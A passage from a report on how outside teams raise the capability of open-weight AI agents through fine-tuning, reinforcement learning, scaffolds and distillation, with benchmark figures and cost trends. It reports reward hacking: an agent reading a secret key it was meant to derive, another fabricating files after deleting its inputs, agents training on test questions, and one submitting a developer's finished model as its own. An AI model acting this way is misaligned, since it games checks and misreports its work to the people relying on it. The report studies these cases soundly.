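where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is a small number such as 16. The training algorithm changes only A and B. A matrix of 5,120 by 5,120, a typical size in a 32-billion-parameter model, holds about 26 million numbers. With r = 16, A and B together hold 163,840, or 0.6% as many.

The method assumes that a new skill requires only a fairly simple change to each matrix. It saves memory because the computer stores corrections and running averages only for A and B. The frozen weights still need two bytes each, or 64 gigabytes in this example. QLoRA compresses them to about half a byte each, or 16 gigabytes. Long trajectories take up further memory. After training, the team can add BA into W, so that the model runs as fast as before, or share A and B as a small separate file.

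LoRA reduces the cost of reinforcement learning less, because the model spends much of its time producing attempts. Ivison and colleagues used six of their eight servers to produce attempts and only two to update the weights. Golubev, Raoof, Shen and their respective colleagues all trained the full set of weights, so their results do not show how well LoRA would work for agents. The favourable GPT-3 result that Chan and colleagues cited involved an earlier kind of model and much shorter tasks.

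### When fine-tuning makes a model worse

Ivison and colleagues skipped fine-tuning because it made their main starting model, Qwen 3.5 9B, worse. On an easier set of 100 command-line tasks, the model's score dropped from 41.9% to 35.5% after fine-tuning on trajectories they had made, and to 31.3% after fine-tuning on a much larger mixture that included other teams' data. The same two datasets raised the older Qwen3-8B's score from 7.3% to 11.5% and 16.4%, respectively. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the changes in Qwen 3.5 9B's score were within the margin of error.

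Imitation helps a model when the examples are better than its own work. Qwen 3.5 9B was already a fair agent when Alibaba released it, and Ivison and colleagues think much of the older data came from teachers too weak to improve it. This cannot be the full explanation, because their own trajectories came from the much stronger Qwen 3.6 27B. About half of those trajectories were failures, which may be part of the reason, although SERA's results suggest that training on failures does little harm.

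Fine-tuning can still help newer models. In *T1* (2026), another recipe for command-line agents, fine-tuning added 5.6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and reinforcement learning added a further 14.6. A team with a strong starting model therefore has to test whether its examples are good enough, and small teams can run fewer of these tests than large ones.

### Unstable runs and gamed rewards

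Reinforcement learning runs often collapse partway through. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, this often happened after about 300 updates. One cause was that the software producing the attempts and the software updating the weights calculated slightly different probabilities for the same text. The training rule depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so small discrepancies can push the weights in the wrong direction. The team reduced the problem by storing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. Making the sandboxes more reliable could also let a run that would have collapsed at 300 updates continue smoothly to 1,000.

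Golubev and colleagues had a similar fault that was harder to notice. Midway through training, they upgraded the program that generated the attempts, and the new version excluded unlikely words by default. Scores improved at first, fell after five to ten rounds, and recovered once the team restored the old setting. The team also warns against the common practice of discarding attempts that run too long, because in many of them the agent is stuck in a loop. Without those attempts, the model gets no penalty for looping and may do it more often.

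Larger groups have these problems too. The *K2-Horizon* team found that training its smallest model on mathematics made the model's answers lose their variety, and reinforcement learning works by comparing different answers. The team fixed this by alternating mathematics with coding. Published fixes like this one help later teams, but they still have to recognise the fault, and each failed run costs as much as a successful one.

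A model can also learn to pass the check without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Weak checks make this more likely. Ivison and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol review the 14,601 tasks they first generated, and it rated the checks in 76.4% of them as too weak to ensure a correct solution. Another 10.9% gave away the answer in the files supplied to the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol then repaired 12,440 tasks. The team kept these and the 1,125 that needed no repair, and dropped the other 1,036. A model trained on the resulting set scored 65.6% on the easier command-line test, compared with 59.8% for one trained on the unrepaired set.

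The repair did not remove the behaviour entirely. In a brief check of the final 9-billion-parameter model, the team found two clear cases:

- In a code-breaking exercise, the agent read the secret key from the program's internal data when it should have worked it out. Its written reasoning called this cheating, but it submitted the answer anyway.
- In an accounting task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to read. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand.

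Both attempts scored zero, so they did not inflate the results. The check was too limited to show how common such behaviour is or whether the training caused it. Golubev and colleagues point to a related weakness in all-or-nothing rewards. An agent that admits it cannot solve a task earns no more than one that submits a bad repair, so training encourages agents to act confidently even when they are unlikely to succeed.

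### Do the gains carry over to other work?

Training a model on one kind of task often improves little else. Raoof and colleagues tested several agents built on Qwen3-32B on tasks outside their specialities. One of them, SERA, scored 49.4% on software repair, up from the original model's 29.1%, but only 9.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 7.5%. It did slightly worse than the original model on a test of code editing in several languages. DeepSWE, which another team trained on software repair with reinforcement learning, scored 42.2% on repair but only 4.9% on Terminal-Bench, below the original model's 7.5%.

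Training on a more varied mixture of tasks produced broader gains. The agent that Raoof and colleagues trained on 100,000 trajectories improved on all seven tests, including five they had not used while developing the training recipe. Its score rose from 9.3% to 44.0% in financial research and from 6.8% to 47.8% in work with medical records.

Tmax's gains also transferred to other tasks and scaffolds. The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, where it had learned to use the command line for geometry. It gained at least eight points in each of four scaffolds, so the improvement was not specific to the scaffold used in training.

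Longer tasks are a harder test. *T1* reports that a 122-billion-parameter model trained on an earlier version of Tmax's tasks scored 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On a benchmark of longer command-line tasks, it averaged 20.3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, averaged 37.3. The agent in *T1* improved on both tests, so command-line practice carries over to longer work to some extent. But a good result on tasks of ordinary length is weak evidence of how an agent will handle much longer ones, where open-weight models already lag most.

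### Does training add abilities or bring them out?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more consistent at what it could already do occasionally. If it only improves consistency, the starting model sets a limit that small teams cannot raise. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question with chess, where they could control everything the models learned. They pre-trained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves after pre-training, the better it solved puzzles after reinforcement learning.

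Reinforcement learning steadily raised the models' success on a single try. It hardly changed how often the larger models found the solution at least once in 16 tries, which suggests it mostly made them more consistent. But on hard puzzles, it sometimes led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text also improved faster under reinforcement learning when it had more pre-training. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the results are only a rough guide to large agents.

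Between the end of fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, the 72-billion-parameter software agent's success rate on a single try rose from 20.5% to 39.0%, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in ten tries rose from 43.0% to 58.4%. The agent may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved tasks, given more tries or fewer formatting errors. Whether training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable may not matter much to a user, because going from one success in 50 tries to one in two turns an agent of little use into one that can do real work.

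The ceiling matters more when the starting model is already strong. When Ivison and colleagues applied their recipe to Qwen 3.6 27B, its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 went from 43.6% to 43.9%, which is within the margin of error. They attribute the lack of a clear gain to Qwen 3.6 already being much better than the 3.5 series. Better tasks might still have helped, since the recipe in *T1* added about 20 points on the same benchmark. As developers do more agent training before release, small teams start with stronger models but need harder tasks and better checks to improve them.

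## How much can software around the model add?

A team can improve an agent by rewriting its scaffold, without training the model. In tests of software work, switching scaffolds has changed the same model's score by from less than one point to nearly 48 points. Rewriting a scaffold takes programming time and some spending on inference, but no training hardware. Users of closed models can improve their scaffolds too, so better scaffolds are more likely to make an open-weight model more capable than to close its gap with closed models.

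### What a scaffold supplies

The simplest scaffolds give a model little more than a command line and a loop. Larger ones, such as OpenCode and Claude Code, add a task list, tools for searching and editing files, and a way to shorten the history when it grows too long. Many also include skills (written procedures the model can load when it needs them) and subagents (extra copies of the model that work on part of the task with a fresh history).

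Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added these parts one at a time to a basic scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. They used the ProgramBench test, in which an agent runs an existing program to see how it behaves and then writes its own version from scratch. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 45.1 in the basic scaffold. File tools added 3.5 points, and subagents with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 4.5.

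Some additions lowered the score, including subagents with general roles such as architecture or test writing. Shortening the history cut the text the model had to process by 77% but lowered the score by 3.9 points, probably because the agent lost details it needed later. With every part switched on, the model scored 51.4, close to the 52.8 it scored in Claude Code. A small team can therefore get most of the benefit of a commercial scaffold from a few well-chosen parts.

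The full scaffold also changed how agents explored. On one program, the agent in the basic scaffold ran the original 133 times and passed only 25% of the tests, while the agent in the full scaffold ran it 43 times and passed 68%. On another program, the agent in the basic scaffold looked at the original three times before it started writing, and passed 62% of the tests. In the full scaffold, it looked 45 times before writing and passed 75%.

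### Repairing small errors

Scaffolds can help most when a model has the right idea but makes small mistakes carrying it out. Dettmers describes working in 2024 with an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model that solved about 0% of SWE-bench, while closed models solved around 30%. Its trajectories showed that it was bad at copying. It would get a function's name slightly wrong, receive an error and abandon a sensible approach.

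Dettmers changed the scaffold to look for the closest real function name, and the solve rate rose to 7%. The model also sometimes left out the marker that ends a tool call, so the scaffold didn't run the tool. Automatically adding the missing marker raised the rate to 14%. Further repairs of this sort, still without any training, raised it to 24%, almost level with the 25% that OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved in the scaffolds of the time.

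Such easy gains run out as models improve. By the time Dettmers returned from a break in 2025, Alibaba had released Qwen 3, and open-weight models were making mostly correct tool calls. Dettmers writes that data had replaced scaffolding as the bottleneck.

### Trying again and checking the result

A scaffold can also run the model several times and keep an attempt that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the checker is always right, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

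1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this gives 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. An agent that fails four times out of five will usually succeed within ten attempts, for up to ten times the cost. Falling inference prices make repeated attempts more attractive.

In practice, attempts at the same task are not independent, because some tasks are too hard for the model. Suppose a model solves half its tasks 40% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is still 20%, but ten attempts will solve only about 50% of the tasks. The 72-billion-parameter software agent from the previous section solved 39.0% of its tasks in one attempt. The formula predicts over 99% in ten attempts, but the agent solved 58.4%.

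Checkers make mistakes too. Suppose one accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, this is about 71%, and further attempts cannot raise it. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that an imperfect checker limits accuracy however much computing power a team uses on new attempts. Retrying therefore works best for code with good tests and helps much less with a business plan, which no program can reliably mark as right or wrong.

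Agents can also check their own work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) compared runs of three open-weight models on 642 software tasks. The odds of success were about twice as high when the agent ran a test after its last edit, even after accounting for the scaffold, programming language and length of the run. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that making every agent test its work would double the odds.

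### Why long tasks remain hard

Small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability q and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability qⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it finishes 100 steps 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% would let it finish 100 steps about 90% of the time.

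Real agents often recover from mistakes, for instance when a test fails, so the formula is too pessimistic for much software work. A scaffold can also catch errors by asking the model for the same step several times and taking a vote. If three independent votes are each right 99% of the time, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time, and the agent has a 97% chance of getting through 100 steps.

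*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used voting to complete a 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million steps, without a mistake. The puzzle's rules determine one correct move at each step, so it is easy to see whether two votes agree. Most work doesn't divide into such clear steps, and voting cannot correct an error that the model makes every time.

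### How a message limit can hide ability

A scaffold's limits can make a model look weaker than it is. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues studied this in October 2026 in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*. CTI-REALM is a defensive security benchmark in which an agent reads a report about an attack and writes a rule to detect it. The benchmark stops an agent after 70 messages, and an agent that hasn't finished by then scores zero for the whole task, including the stages it has completed.

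Garg and colleagues tested 19 open-weight and seven closed models on 50 tasks. These are the results for six of the leading models with a limit of 300 messages, which no counted run reached:

| Model | Type | Score (0 to 1) | Cost of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | Open-weight | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 0.71 | $28 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 0.70 | $20 |
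| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.69 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.68 | At least $9 |

The best open-weight and closed models already scored about the same under the 70-message limit, with Kimi K3 at 0.69 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.01 lower. The higher limit mainly helped cheaper models that had been running out of messages. DeepSeek V4 Flash had hit the old limit on 12 of the 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. GLM-5.3-flash gained even more and ranked first.

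The order at the top is uncertain. The score of 0.74 combines an earlier run with reruns of two unfinished tasks, and a complete run of GLM-5.3-flash at 300 messages scored 0.70. The comparison also left out two newer closed models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so it shows that open-weight models can match strong closed ones on this kind of work, sometimes at a small fraction of the cost, but it doesn't show that they match the frontier.

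### Models that write scaffolds

Models can now do some of the scaffold design. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for weaker ones, using four tests of reasoning about what other people believe. The strong models could practise on 5% of the questions. The best scaffold raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini, a small closed model, from 49% to 91% without any training.

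Much of the improvement came from replacing the model's reasoning with ordinary code. This worked because many of the questions followed regular patterns, and fixed rules could work out the answers on one of the four tests. Gains this large are unlikely on less predictable work. Still, a small team could briefly rent a strong closed model to design a scaffold, then use that scaffold with a cheaper open-weight model.

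DeepReinforce trained Ornith, a family of open-weight models, to write their own scaffolds. It built version 1.0 on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, in sizes from 9 billion to 397 billion parameters. For each practice task, the model writes a scaffold and then attempts the task with it, and reinforcement learning improves both the scaffold and the attempt. Willison (2026), in *Ornith-1.0*, found little information about the company. He ran a 20-gigabyte version of the 35-billion-parameter model on his own machine and found that it handled long series of tool calls well.

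The largest Ornith-1.0 model scored 77.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Ornith's model card. The Qwen model of the same size scored 53.5, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 70.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85. In August, Ornith (2026) reported that version 1.5 scored 86.1. On DeepSWE, a software benchmark with the same name as the agent mentioned earlier, Ornith-1.5 scored 56.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 59.0.

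In version 1.5, the model also invents its own practice tasks. The training algorithm rewards each task according to

task reward = validity × difficulty × novelty.

The difficulty term is highest when the model solves the task in 20% of its attempts. The model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts if they all fail, but at that success rate this happens only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). As the model gets better at a task, the reward for inventing it falls, which pushes the model to invent harder tasks.

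It is hard to tell how much the self-written scaffolds contributed. DeepReinforce tested Ornith-1.0 in ordinary scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench, it scored about the same in Claude Code (78.2) as in Terminus-2 (77.5), a simple scaffold that works through the command line. The improvement must therefore be mostly in the weights. Practice at writing scaffolds may have made the model better at planning, but the additional reinforcement learning could have had much the same effect without that practice.

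### A scaffold that one developer started

OpenClaw shows how quickly a scaffold can spread. Peter Steinberger, an Austria-based programmer, began it in November 2025 as what he calls a "playground project". Less than three months later, it had 10,000 code changes from 600 contributors (Willison, 2026). Steinberger then joined OpenAI, and the project moved to an independent non-profit foundation. OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new installations a week in its launch announcement, though this figure measures popularity rather than ability.

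OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and works with either a hosted or a local model. Users give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can browse the web, change files and run commands. It also remembers earlier conversations and can write new skills for itself. It is free under the MIT licence. By default, it sends the foundation only a daily version check, which users can turn off.

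### Do closed models gain just as much?

A better scaffold narrows the gap between an open-weight model and a closed one only if it helps the open-weight model more. If the closed model leads by 10 points and both gain 8, the open-weight model is more capable but still trails by 10.

Shi and colleagues tested nine models on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks. Each model ran once in Terminus-2 and once in a commercial scaffold. For the commercial scaffold, the three leading closed models used their developers' own, while the open-weight models used Anthropic's Claude Code.

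| Model | Type | Terminus-2 | Commercial scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 19.5% | 28.0% | +8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 15.9% | 20.7% | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 11.0% | 13.4% | +2.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 9.8% | 8.5% | −1.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 8.5% | 6.1% | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 3.7% | 4.9% | +1.2 |

The gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 doubled from 9.7 to 19.5 points. The small changes for the open-weight models mean little, since each task is worth 1.2 points and each model attempted it only once in each scaffold. The closed models also benefited from using software designed for them. Even so, the results suggest that companies that develop a model and its scaffold together gain an advantage that outsiders cannot easily copy.

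Other comparisons are more favourable to open-weight models. *AgencyBench* (2026) also found that closed models did best in their own developers' scaffolds, but two open-weight models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, improved by 10.6% and 8.6% in Anthropic's scaffold. That test covered only ten scenarios. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Verified scores that differ between scaffolds by up to 15 points for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking and 11 for GPT-5. The largest difference it cites for a single model is nearly 48 points, on a smaller version of that test. On another software test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

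The type of task explains some of the disagreement. On bug repair, Hu and colleagues found that weaker Qwen models gained about 6 points from OpenCode, while the strongest gained 2.7. On open-ended work such as ProgramBench, only the strongest models gained consistently. Dan and colleagues likewise found that on software repair, the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two points across three scaffolds, while those of Inkling, a weaker open-weight model, varied by 7.5. But those two stronger models already solved at least 95% of the tasks, which left little room for improvement. The scaffold still affected cost, as Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

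A model can also be too weak to benefit from a better scaffold. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) repeatedly improved the scaffolds of several models on a planning test. Most models that could already write reasonable plans did better, but the three weakest gained nothing measurable after five rounds. More training would probably help those models more than further work on their scaffolds.

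Whether smaller or larger models gain more from a better scaffold can depend on how the gain is measured. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares scaffolds on models from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Switching from the Pi scaffold to Mingbird raised the smallest model's score from 0.172 to 0.664 and the largest model's from 0.893 to 0.968. The smallest model gained far more points, but the switch removed a larger share of the largest model's failures (70%, compared with 59%).

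Scaffolds also matter less than the choice of model. In a separate comparison of eight closed models on 54 benchmarks, Shi and colleagues found that the difference between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the difference between the best and worst scaffolds. The models ranged from very small to leading ones, so the ratio would be smaller for a team choosing among strong models. But a team that starts with a weak model will usually gain more from switching to a better one than from refining its scaffold.

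## Why can a model gain capability after its release?

A model's released weights stay the same, but the methods for using and retraining them keep improving. Tests on release day measure only what the model can do with the methods available then. Better methods may make it much more capable a year later, and the developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

### Abilities that later methods bring out

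Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, two months before OpenAI's o1-preview introduced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In February 2025, researchers published s1, a set of 1,000 questions with reasoning traces written by a stronger model. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on those traces could plausibly turn it into a reasoning model at very little cost. Nobody testing the model in July 2024 could have measured that ability, because the method for bringing it out did not exist yet.

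Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), who made the dataset, used it to train a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $20 to rent. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they also made it reason for longer. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 45%. In August 2025 the start-up Nous Research turned Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model, Hermes 4, but used about five million training examples. Llama 3.1 405B could therefore be trained to reason after its release, though perhaps not for as little as $20.

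If later methods can draw out abilities that nobody could elicit at release, tests of present ability understate what a developer has given away. One proposed remedy is to measure a release by its training compute and by how well the model predicts text, since these are better guides to how much there is to draw out. A common approximation for the first is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

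For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a test text and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The chess experiments described earlier, in which better prediction went with larger gains from later training, support this approach.

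Both measures have weaknesses. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes models from different developers hard to compare. Training compute is easier to write into a rule, but it doesn't capture improvements in data and algorithms, or much of what a small model can learn from a stronger model's outputs.

The main alternative is to set the limit at a demonstrated ability, such as copying itself and surviving without human help, and to allow the release of any model that falls short of it. Such a limit is easier to explain to legislators. But a model released just below it could cross it after a few months of better fine-tuning and scaffolding. The limit would therefore need a safety margin, and nobody knows how wide to make it.

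### How much later methods have been worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, proposed a common unit for these improvements. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If S(C) is the score of a model trained with compute C, and S⁺ is that model's score after the improvement, the gain G satisfies

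S(G × C) = S⁺.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. Most of these techniques improved benchmark performance by more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

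Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 5-fold gain equals one year of frontier growth, and a 20-fold gain equals ln 20 / ln 5 ≈ 1.9 years.

These figures probably overstate what a small team can gain today. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments, and each gain applies only to particular tasks. Improvements may also overlap, so two 5-fold gains may combine to less than 25-fold. Since 2023, developers have built many of these methods into their models before release, which leaves less for outsiders to add. This may be why the Tmax recipe failed to improve Qwen 3.6 27B.

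### Who benefits when costs fall?

Efficiency improvements also benefit the companies at the frontier. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone gets more performance for the same money, so the best-funded developers move further ahead and tend to discover new abilities first.

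Suppose a laboratory trains a model for $300 million, and the cost of training to that level falls by two-thirds each year. A team with $10,000 could train an equally good model after a little over nine years. By then, $300 million would buy the laboratory the equivalent of 30,000 times its original compute. Laboratories also keep raising their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. If the laboratory releases its model openly, the team gets the finished weights on the first day instead of waiting nine years.

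The cost of running models has fallen faster still. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise research at Epoch AI on the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. On average, the cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Work that costs C₀ today would therefore cost

C(t) = C₀ / 13ᵗ

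after t years. A project that needs $1 million of AI use would cost about $77,000 a year later and $5,900 after two years. A sum that only a company could spend would come within reach of an individual.

This rate is an average, and the decline slows with time. Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls 75-fold a year, perhaps because the first company to get there can briefly charge a premium. Two years later, the cost falls 4.7-fold a year, so $1 million would fall only to about $213,000 in a year. Costs also fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold) than in games (7- to 10-fold). Earlier estimates vary even more; *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 3.23-fold on AIME problems and 24.5-fold on an easier mathematics test.

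Much of the 13-fold saving comes from switching to newer models, so any one set of weights does not become 13 times cheaper to run. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The tests consist of puzzles and questions with clear answers, so the cost of long agent tasks, which involve retries and checks, may fall more slowly.

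*The Price of Progress* finds that the price of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching a fixed score falls. Both of Pilz, Heim and Brown's effects therefore appear in running costs as well as in training.

The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier companies' models also get cheaper at any given level of capability. OpenAI's own figures lend this some support. Kaliaperumal (2026) found in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* that GPT-5.6 Luna beat GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship of eleven weeks earlier, on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work at a fifth of the price per token. However, Luna lost on 14 of the 23 tests overall and was much worse at recalling details from long texts. Cheap closed models may well keep ordinary customers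 from switching to open ones, but they don't meet the needs of someone who wants a model that no company can monitor or cut off.

### Learning from stronger models

Distillation, which the SERA team used, can improve an older model (the student) by fine-tuning it on the replies of a newer, stronger one (the teacher). In the original version, the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Closed services generally return only text, so outsiders train on the text alone. The s1 traces, for example, came from a closed Google model.

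A model trained by distillation tends to approach its teacher's performance without clearly exceeding it, as SERA's specialised models did. Distillation is therefore better for catching up with frontier models than for surpassing them, but each new frontier model gives every older open-weight model a better teacher.

Governments now argue about how much Chinese developers have relied on this method. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, breaking the providers' terms of use and using intermediaries to get around restrictions. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but call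 these campaigns the "core" of the companies' development strategy and say the campaigns made frontier models much quicker and cheaper to build.

The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

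The two governments agree that distillation is widespread and useful, but they disagree about whether these companies did anything improper. Outside evidence on how much the companies gained is limited. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, closed developers could widen the gap by protecting their outputs better, but this would achieve less if distillation is one factor among several.

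### Can AI agents do the training?

Post-training still takes expertise that many small teams lack. If an AI agent could supply it, far more people could improve a downloaded model.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pre-trained model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training programs. Each agent worked on four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven tests covering mathematics, science, code, tool use, writing and health advice. Renting the chip cost at most about $30 a run.

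In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to train a model to write short programs. Its first training job used 203,000 examples and ran out of time after almost six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and trained again. After a final round with 30,000 examples, the model solved 37% of the problems, up from none. Claude's own usage cost $4.62.

| What produced the result | Type of agent | Average score |
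|---|---|---|
| Developers' own post-trained versions | – | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Closed | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenCode | Closed | 21.6 |
| No training, but worked examples in the prompt | – | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenCode | Closed | 17.3 |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | Open-weight | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | Open-weight | 10.3 |
| No training and no examples | – | 7.5 |

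The best closed agent beat the best open-weight one by 9.3 points, or by 7.7 points in the same scaffold. No open-weight agent did as well as putting worked examples in the prompt, and only five of the closed set-ups did better. Rank and colleagues explain that much of the early gain comes from teaching a model to answer in the right format. The agents did better on narrow goals. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of tool calls, compared with 67% for Google's own general-purpose version.

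These results date from early 2026, and progress was quick. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had scored 9.9. But some agents broke the rules. A checking model flagged 12 of Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs, mostly for training on test questions or close copies of them. Kimi K2.5 failed to train one model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score. A small team that delegates training to an agent would need its own hidden tests, or it could end up with a model that has only memorised the answers.

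In *LLMZERO*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the narrower job of adjusting the settings of a reinforcement-learning run. One agent studies graphs of the training so far, picks a saved version of the model and resumes training from there with new settings. Another checks the runs every 15 minutes and stops any that look unpromising. In a chemistry task, the first agent detected that the model was suddenly drifting from its original behaviour and raised the penalty for drift fivefold.

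Qwen3-4B improved on its original scores by 9% to 140% across four tasks. Its chemistry score rose from 16.9% to 40.5% and its music theory score from 51.4% to 82.2%. A simple search over fixed settings got within 6% to 15% of the agents' results, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself. Using the agents cost only $48 in total, but the search took between 4,159 and 10,013 GPU-hours, compared with about 960 for SERA's $2,000 recipe. The experiment compares search methods, so it doesn't measure the gap between open-weight and closed agents.

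A third kind of post-training uses no training runs. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) tests how well agents can inspect a small model's weights and change them directly. The agents can test their edits by running the model, but they cannot use gradients, the calculations that ordinary training relies on. GPT-6.1 Sol led with 51.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 37.6. The best open-weight agent, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 7.5.

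This gap is much wider than in *PostTrainBench*, but the comparison leaves out the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Qwen3.8-27B scored about the same as two small closed models, GPT-6 Luna (6.8) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (8.9). The open-weight agents were persistent. MiniMax-M2.7 changed the weights in 98% of its runs, but 84% of its edits achieved nothing.

One successful edit is good evidence of latent ability. SmolLM2-360M, a tiny model, could turn 34% of questions into correct database queries. GPT-6.1 Sol raised this to 97% by changing 0.00026% of the weights, or fewer than a thousand numbers. That is hardly enough to contain a query language, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. The strongest agents found such edits mainly by trial and error. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to design its edits by reasoning, with few chances to test them, its score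 on four skills fell from 73.4 to 37.2.

### Where the gains stop

Training cannot draw out some abilities because the model doesn't have them. In LLMZERO's chemistry task, nine kinds of problem stayed at 0% under every training method. Several required the model to write valid descriptions of molecules in a specialised notation. Fang and colleagues conclude that no training strategy can elicit a skill that a 4-billion-parameter model fundamentally lacks. Direct editing also had little success. When agents tried to improve half-billion-parameter models at completing functions in 20 programming languages, none averaged more than 3.2 out of 100.

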